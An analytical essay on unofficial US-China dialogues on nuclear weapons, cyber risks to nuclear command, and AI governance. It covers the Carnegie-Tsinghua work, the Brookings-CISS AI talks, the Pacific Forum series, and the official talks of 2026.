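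The project began in 2017. The two teams held four working meetings, one in Washington and three in Beijing. They also held seminars in Shanghai in 2018 and Beijing in 2019, and more than ten online sessions. They published the results in English and Chinese in April 2021, after checking the two versions against each other word by word. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, supported the Carnegie team, and the China-United States Exchange Foundation supported the Shanghai institutes.

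Three of the seven authors, George Perkovich, Ariel Levite and Lyu Jinghua, belonged to the Carnegie team. The other four were Lu Chuanying and Xu Manshu of the Shanghai institutes, Fan Yang of Xiamen University, and Li Bin, who had by then left his Carnegie post. The authors consulted fourteen Chinese experts, including Tong Zhao and people from the Chinese military's National Defense University and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. The American advisers included a retired general who had been deputy commander of US Cyber Command.

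Before starting, the experts checked that both governments would welcome the research, though neither promised to endorse it. They used only public information and did not know what either country could do to the other's nuclear networks, so their scenarios are arguments about what could happen rather than accounts of actual incidents.

In the central scenario, each government has a sensible motive for entering the other's command network, which is one of the best places to find early warning of a nuclear attack. Access might even be reassuring if it showed that no attack was coming. But as one veteran cyber operator told the authors, "when you are in, you are in". An intruder who can copy information from a network can often disrupt it too.

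If Chinese technicians then discover an American intruder, they have to work out whether they are looking at a malfunction, a spy or the first stage of an attack, and even a long investigation may not settle it. Their leaders already fear an American first strike and know of reports that the United States has used cyber operations to disrupt North Korean missiles before launch. The leaders may conclude that the intruder is there to stop China from retaliating, and feel pressure to act while they still control their weapons.

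How officials interpret a network intrusion depends heavily on the political setting, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that in peacetime Chinese officials see a 1% chance that the United States is inside their network to prepare an attack, and a 19% chance that it is there only to spy. If the two kinds of intrusion look the same and are equally easy to detect, officials who find an intruder should raise their estimate of the first possibility from 1% to 5%. In a crisis they might start from 10% and 30%, and the same technical evidence should raise their estimate from 10% to 25%.

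Chinese spying on American networks poses the same danger. The Chinese participants regarded their country as a much weaker cyber power than the United States, and assumed Washington knew that China could not disable the American arsenal. Chinese operators might therefore think that such spying carried little risk. American officials who do not share these assumptions could see an intrusion as a grave threat.

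An intruder may not know that a system has a nuclear role. China may use one command system for both conventional and nuclear missiles, and the Pentagon planned to link its nuclear command more closely with a new network for all its forces. A spy interested in conventional operations, or in the power supply to a base, could therefore enter a system that supports nuclear weapons. An attack meant to disable conventional forces could likewise damage nuclear communications. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, because the people who run cyber operations often know little about nuclear command, and vice versa.

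A crisis can start without an intrusion. If officials already suspect an attack, they may blame an ordinary malfunction on the other country. A third party could also deceive them. The authors cite the hackers, apparently from Russia, who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics and planted false evidence pointing to North Korea. A Chinese scholar had raised this danger with Painter six years before.

A government that fears losing contact with its forces might let local commanders launch without further orders, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles. Either step makes its arsenal harder to disable but raises the risk of a launch by mistake. The other government may also see either step as preparation for a first strike.

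### What the authors recommended

The least controversial proposal was for each government to supervise its own cyber operations more strictly. Before approving an operation, officials would ask how a foreign government would react if it discovered the intrusion, whether the software could spread, and what would happen if someone else captured and reused it. They would also check that the operation was legal and controlled by a clear chain of command. Each country could do this in secret without trusting the other, although explaining its procedures to the other side would help further.

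The authors also favoured making nuclear networks harder to disrupt, for example with backup power and less exposure to the internet. A Chinese participant welcomed the idea of each side isolating its own systems, but said that measures designed to offset the other side's nuclear capability would look threatening.

A promise to stay out of each other's core nuclear networks was much more divisive. In the most ambitious version, the two governments would agree on a general list of forbidden targets, such as command posts and early-warning satellites. Alternatively, each could name some of its own systems. In the most modest version, neither would reveal a list, but a government that found an intruder in a sensitive system would notify the other, which would be expected to withdraw or explain itself.

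Chinese participants generally welcomed these ideas, while the Americans found them inadvisable or impractical. The Americans expected China to start any war, and did not want to give up a means of limiting its ability to escalate. They also doubted that Beijing would keep such a promise, and neither side could easily verify it. The disclosures the schemes require are another difficulty, because a list of protected systems shows an adversary which targets are valuable, and notifying an intruder reveals that he has been detected.

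The positions were reversed on third parties. American experts wanted each government to take responsibility for hackers operating from its territory or under its direction. Chinese experts doubted this was feasible in the political climate of the time. Other proposals included not interfering with early-warning satellites and requiring a country's highest leaders to approve any cyber attack on nuclear command.

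All the participants agreed that the two governments should quickly open a dialogue on these risks, but they disagreed about whether trust or concrete steps had to come first. According to Perkovich and colleagues, American officials believe that concrete steps build trust, and want China to acknowledge its offensive cyber forces. Chinese officials believe that trust must come first, and regard requests for information without it as another form of spying. Yan Xuetong had been closer to the American position in 2011, when he advised looking for workable solutions without first trying to overcome mistrust.

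This disagreement is hard to resolve because each side is asking the other to take the first risk. The proposals for internal supervision are therefore the most useful part of the study, since a government that wants to avoid an accidental nuclear crisis has reason to adopt them whatever the other government does.

### Carnegie's dialogues with CISS

After the centre became Carnegie China, the Carnegie Endowment continued to meet Tsinghua scholars through the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS, unrelated to the Washington think tank CSIS). CISS published accounts of these Track 2 dialogues, but Carnegie does not seem to have issued its own. The CISS accounts are shorter than the earlier Carnegie–Tsinghua summaries and emphasise points of agreement.

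The first appears to have taken place at CISS on 10 October 2023. Paul Haenle chaired it with Da Wei, the director of CISS. Technology and cybersecurity was one of five topics, alongside Ukraine, the South China Sea, trade and the general state of relations. CISS (2023) reports a warning that uncontrolled technological races would increase global instability, and a suggestion that the two countries could begin to cooperate on climate change and the governance of AI.

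The next meeting, on 26 and 27 September 2024, had little to do with new technology. Evan Feigenbaum, Carnegie's vice president for studies, moderated it with Da. One session covered US–China relations, including the risk that the two economies and scientific communities would separate. The other was about Russia's war in Ukraine. Carnegie brought two of its Russia specialists, Eugene Rumer and Eric Ciaramella, and the discussion extended to nuclear deterrence and energy trade. According to CISS (2024), Chinese experts repeated that their country was neutral and wanted a negotiated peace. That is Beijing's official position, so the account does not show what they might have said more freely in private.

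On 3 April 2025, the two institutions met online to discuss only AI. Rick Waters, then director of Carnegie China, and Da chaired the meeting. Scott Singer of Carnegie spoke about balancing competition with cooperation and about how Americans assessed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Dong Ting of CISS objected to viewing AI only in terms of geopolitics.

A second session dealt with the spread of AI to developing countries. Lu Chuanying, who co-wrote the 2021 nuclear study, said that these countries wanted AI for their development but often could not manage its risks. Sam Winter-Levy of Carnegie described three competing views of AI exports within the US government. CISS (2025) reports a consensus that the two countries should coordinate more on AI safety standards and share their experience of regulation. Participants also discussed a global system for monitoring misuse by non-state groups.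 CISS does not specify any standard that participants thought both countries should adopt, so they may have agreed only on the general aim.

The subject changed again on 15 October 2025, when Feigenbaum and Da chaired sessions on world trade, US–China economic policy, India's position between the two powers, and groupings such as BRICS and the Quad. The experts thought India was trying to keep its independence under growing pressure from the US–China rivalry. They also wanted governments to separate economic questions from national security where possible. CISS (2025) calls this the fourth exchange with Carnegie in three years, which matches the four meetings described here. Neither institution seems to have announced another in 2026.

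The agenda changed so much between meetings that the series could hardly have worked through a technical problem as the 2021 project did. It was better suited to exchanging views on the most pressing issues of the time.

### The separate Brookings dialogue on AI

CISS also runs a longer and more specialised dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. Carnegie does not run that dialogue, but it is easy to confuse with Carnegie's own because Dong, Lu and CISS deputy director Xiao Qian have taken part in both.

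The dialogue between Brookings and CISS grew out of a conference session on AI that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao recalls that Brookings then proposed the dialogue to the chair of CISS, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The first round took place that October. The Minderoo Foundation, Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's charity, funded the dialogue. The teams usually met in third countries and moved online during the pandemic.

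The participants published nothing for the first few years, which made it easier to speak frankly. Each team wrote memos before the early rounds, including some on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought these especially valuable. If each country believes the other does not understand the dangers and will rush ahead, each has a reason to neglect safety itself. Reading the other team's analysis weakened that reason.

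The teams also discussed invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, avoided saying which country had caused the accident. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also compiled a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024, after finding that they used terms such as "human control" differently.

The dialogue has continued regularly. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025) describes a November meeting in Dubai, where experts used specific cases to discuss how to sort AI risks into tiers. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026. According to CISS (2026), they worked on what "loss of control" over AI means and on the misuse of AI by non-state groups. The two teams met again in Geneva that June, between formal rounds.

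Lu, who has worked on both subjects, thinks AI may be easier to discuss than cyber operations. At the Brookings event he said that states accused one another of breaking cyber norms because nobody could verify their behaviour, whereas AI safety was more technical and no country wanted to lose control of its systems. His argument is persuasive for accidents but less so for deliberate military uses of AI, which may be as hard to verify as cyber operations.

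## Did the dialogues build strategic trust?

The dialogues probably did not build strategic trust, if that means each government's confidence that the other does not intend to threaten its basic security. China's nuclear arsenal has nearly doubled since 2020, the United States is building a much larger missile defense, and Zhao wrote in September 2026 that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship. But a few seminars a year could hardly have prevented this, so it is more useful to ask whether they achieved anything smaller.

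The dialogues might have helped participants understand the other country better, given younger experts experience, brought ideas to governments, and led a government to change its policy. A policy change would matter most and is the hardest to prove, because officials rarely explain where their ideas came from. None of these results is the same as trust, since an American who comes to understand Chinese nuclear planning better may find it more alarming.

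### What the centre achieved

The centre's summaries report what participants argued, so they are weak evidence of what anyone learned. Some sessions clearly conveyed information, such as Acton's 2012 talk on prompt global strike. But Chinese participants made much the same case against American missile defense in 2010, 2018 and 2019. They may have understood the American position and still found it unconvincing.

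The evidence about training is better, though it comes mostly from one career. Wu Riqiang was a doctoral candidate when he spoke at the first seminar in 2010 and an associate professor by the time he joined the 2018 panel. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) cites two of his journal articles, from 2013 and 2020, on the Chinese debate about how certain retaliation must be to deter an attack. Roberts is a former Pentagon official for nuclear policy, so Wu's work had reached at least one of the Americans it was about.

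The centre therefore gave an early platform to Wu, who became a serious contributor to the debate. It is much harder to show that the centre helped him become one, because he was already studying at Tsinghua and might have had the same career without the seminar. To measure the centre's effect, someone would have to find out what became of the other students who spoke in 2010, including those who never came back.

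Some ideas certainly reached US officials, because Christopher Painter and Neile Miller heard Chinese experts' views in person in 2012, but it is not known what they did with them. The summaries name no serving Chinese official at the security meetings, so ideas probably reached Beijing mainly through the Chinese scholars' own contacts. Carnegie says the findings of its later dialogues go to both governments. The summaries do not connect any meeting to a change in policy.

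### The Pacific Forum dialogue

A separate and much better documented series of Track 1.5 nuclear talks gives some idea of what unofficial dialogue can achieve under more favourable conditions. The participants met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, in Beijing and Hawaii. For most of that period, the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran the talks with Chinese partners close to the military and the foreign ministry. The US Defense Department spent about $5 million on the series, or roughly $230,000 a meeting.

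The participants included officers of the Second Artillery, now the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. At first these officers sat along the wall and rarely spoke, but they later presented papers.

Progress was slow. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) estimate in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that the two sides needed four or five years to reach a common understanding of basic concepts. The word "deterrence" was one of the worst problems. Li Bin explained in *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (2011) that the Chinese military uses the usual translation, *weishe*, to mean coercion. An American who spoke of strengthening deterrence could therefore seem to be announcing a threat.

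Later meetings were more candid. Role-playing exercises helped, and members of the Chinese delegation began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. In 2008, according to Roberts, the Americans learned that Chinese leaders had reviewed whether to keep their no-first-use pledge, abandon it or attach conditions to it. The leaders had decided to improve the quality of their nuclear force before considering a large increase in its size. Yao Yunzhu, the retired major general who was a discussant at the centre's 2016 event, recalls in the same volume that the Americans eventually stopped questioning whether the pledge was genuine but still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances.

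Knowledge of this kind can go out of date. Chinese delegates also said that Beijing would not seek parity with the United States. China is still far from parity, but its preference for quality over numbers does not seem to have lasted.

The dialogue had much less effect on policy. For example, Chinese experts explained that because China planned only small-scale retaliation, it did not reassure them to hear that American missile defenses were not meant to stop a large-scale attack. Roberts, who had worked on this policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013 and otherwise defends the dialogue, concluded that Washington had not adapted its assurances to what it had learned.

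American delegates, some of them very senior, also accepted that the United States was vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. They called this an "objective fact", but said no president could formally accept it in front of Congress, the public and allies such as Japan.

In China, too, leaders ignored the experts. The Obama administration had invited Beijing to hold official talks on strategic stability, and the Chinese experts apparently all agreed that Beijing should accept. The Communist Party refused, and one Chinese participant told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

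The Defense Department withdrew its support in 2019, and the dialogue formally ended in early 2020 after the Chinese hosts failed to reschedule a meeting in Beijing. Fewer senior Chinese officers were attending by then, and the Americans had long warned that they would not accept unofficial talks as a permanent substitute for official ones. Yao puts more weight on Washington's actions. The Chinese side postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting after the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese military department and its head. Visas became harder to get, and several Chinese participants faced harassment at American airports.

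Participants differed about how valuable the dialogue had been. Roberts called it a success that had exceeded expectations. Yao thought it had built personal trust and improved the advice both governments received. Lewis Dunn, a former US arms control official, agreed that it had built trust among participants but thought the effect had faded and that the group kept returning to the same complaints.

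Li Bin thought the talks had helped the two expert communities reach some agreements. He objected to treating Chinese transparency as the goal, because he saw it only as a means to stability. He proposed that the two governments exchange assurances instead. The United States would say that it did not intend to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and China would say that it did not intend to match the size of the American arsenal.

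These are all participants' judgements, and the Defense Department agency that paid for the dialogue also sponsored Santoro and Gromoll's review, so their criticisms are stronger evidence than their praise. In 2022, Santoro still thought both countries had benefited. But he wrote that without official talks, nobody could determine whether the meetings had moved the governments closer to such talks or had been mere "talk shops".

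Unofficial nuclear talks resumed in March 2024 after a five-year gap, and Santoro organised them on the American side. The Japan Times calls them both "semi-official" and Track 2. The Americans said they worried that China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it faced defeat in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates replied that they were "absolutely convinced" they could win without nuclear weapons. This was useful evidence of Chinese confidence, but it did not address what China would do if it were losing.

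### Carnegie's explanations for the lack of progress

Three people at Carnegie tried to explain in 2011 and 2012 why nuclear dialogue was achieving so little. Lora Saalman thought Washington was being too vague. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A path toward greater U.S.-China nuclear cooperation* (2011), she urged both governments to define strategic stability and to make concrete offers on subjects such as missile defense and no first use. She also wanted to resume visits between the two countries' nuclear laboratories, which had ended in the late 1990s after American allegations of Chinese spying. Without such steps, she wrote, it would be "nearly impossible" to move from ambiguity to strategic trust.

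Her diagnosis has held up fairly well. As late as 2022, Santoro wrote that official documents had never defined strategic stability, and that some Chinese experts had blamed Beijing's refusal to talk on the lack of a precise American definition. This may have been an excuse, but Washington could easily have removed it. Beijing still seems to want something in return for restraint. Trump said in November 2026 that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 American ones. One of Saalman's proposals has resurfaced in a similar form. Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration is pressing for such visits.

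Li Bin argued that the Second Artillery was reluctant to talk because it lacked experience. In his 2011 article he compared its officers with the scientists who design China's nuclear weapons. Both groups did secret work and faced foreign pressure to talk, but the scientists took part readily. They had attended international meetings since the late 1980s, and many of the younger ones had trained at American universities and laboratories. Li concluded that expertise explained the difference and that more pressure would not help.

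Comparing two organisations cannot settle this, because scientists and missile officers differ in other ways. For example, international exchange is normal for scientists but unusual for officers. Later events support half of Li's argument. Second Artillery officers did become more active as they gained experience, and American threats to end the Pacific Forum dialogue did not produce official talks. But Li also expected growing expertise to prepare the way for effective talks between the two militaries "in the near future", and the Party still refused to allow such talks in the middle of the decade, although the experts were ready by then.

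Li also rejected the idea that unofficial talks made the Chinese military less willing to hold official ones, but there is now evidence against his view. Santoro and Gromoll report that Chinese delegates began to say official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. If the delegates meant it, the dialogue was delaying the official talks it was supposed to prepare for.

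Acton thought that the agenda was too narrow. The United States had a huge lead in nuclear weapons, so China expected to lose from any discussion confined to them. By his count, a decade of American effort had produced three rounds of official talks, in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and a commitment to write a glossary. (The 2008 round dealt only with nuclear strategy, so Santoro's statement that the governments had never held a dedicated nuclear dialogue is slightly too strong.)

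Acton proposed adding conventional weapons, where the two countries were more evenly matched. Each could tell the other how many long-range precision missiles it planned to buy over the next five years. China's figure would include the DF-21D anti-ship missile, and America's would include the weapons of its prompt global strike programme. He thought even a Chinese refusal would be informative, because China ought to find the offer attractive if its aims were defensive, but he admitted that a refusal alone would prove little.

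Washington does not seem to have tried this. Roberts wrote in 2020 that it had still not defined an approach to arms control that might attract China by addressing its concerns. The two countries held their most recent bilateral arms control meeting in November 2023. China declined to continue because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Acton was right that nuclear talks are hard to separate from the rest of the relationship, but exchanging missile data would not have removed that objection.

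Official contact has since revived a little. American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss US allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. At the Shenzhen summit that November, Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that Washington and Moscow must first make deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals. It is too early to tell whether he has dropped it.

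### The more hopeful case of AI

The case that unofficial talks on AI influenced governments is stronger. A participant said they helped put AI on the leaders' agenda in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi in California. The timing fits, since the dialogue between Brookings and CISS had been running for four years by then. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and CISS teams had found that they used some terms differently, including "human control".

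Brookings says its dialogue rests on mutual interest, not trust. This would explain why the dialogue could make progress while the nuclear relationship deteriorated. Each country can want to avoid an accident, or to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, without believing in the other's good intentions. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that agreement may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons meet than on other nuclear or AI questions. The institute is starting a project on the subject, so it has some reason to be optimistic.

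The rival explanation is that official talks begin when leaders want them, whatever the experts have prepared. Dunn called leaders' vision the most critical starting point for any new nuclear dialogue. On the eve of the Shenzhen summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, similarly argued in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to start talks, would be a significant outcome.

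The official AI talks of 2026 fit this explanation well. Trump and Xi met in May and September. Shortly before the September summit, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two presidents then agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as well as a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that Washington's uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". Both mention a "next exchange" in or by November.

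On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the November exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries planned to share methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Bessent also spoke of keeping human judgment in command of the technology. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is not clear whether the exchange took place.

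Political will better explains when these talks began. Unofficial dialogue may have had more influence on what officials discuss, since Bessent's list resembles subjects that the Brookings and CISS teams had covered. The resemblance is weak evidence, because many governments and companies were discussing the same ideas. An official's account of where a particular proposal came from would be much stronger evidence.

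### Unofficial nuclear talks in November 2026

Unofficial nuclear talks have continued alongside the official ones. On 9 and 10 November 2026, ten days before the Shenzhen announcement, NTI held its third dialogue with Chinese experts and former officials on nuclear "fail-safe" reviews. In these reviews, a government examines its own nuclear weapon systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, led the American team in Beijing. NTI's partners were the Grandview Institution, which is a Beijing think tank, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Participants worked on principles for the reviews and compared views on the new risks AI might create.

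Fail-safe reviews are a sensible subject because, like the internal supervision of cyber operations that Perkovich and his co-authors proposed in 2021, they do not depend on trusting the other side. The third meeting also gives some support to NTI's argument, in *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*, that unofficial talks can preserve cooperation when official diplomacy stalls. NTI names the five Americans but none of the Chinese participants, so outsiders cannot judge how close the Chinese team was to decision-makers. The new official dialogue on nuclear risks will be a better test of influence. If fail-safe reviews appear on its agenda, NTI will have a stronger claim than the centre can make from its summaries.
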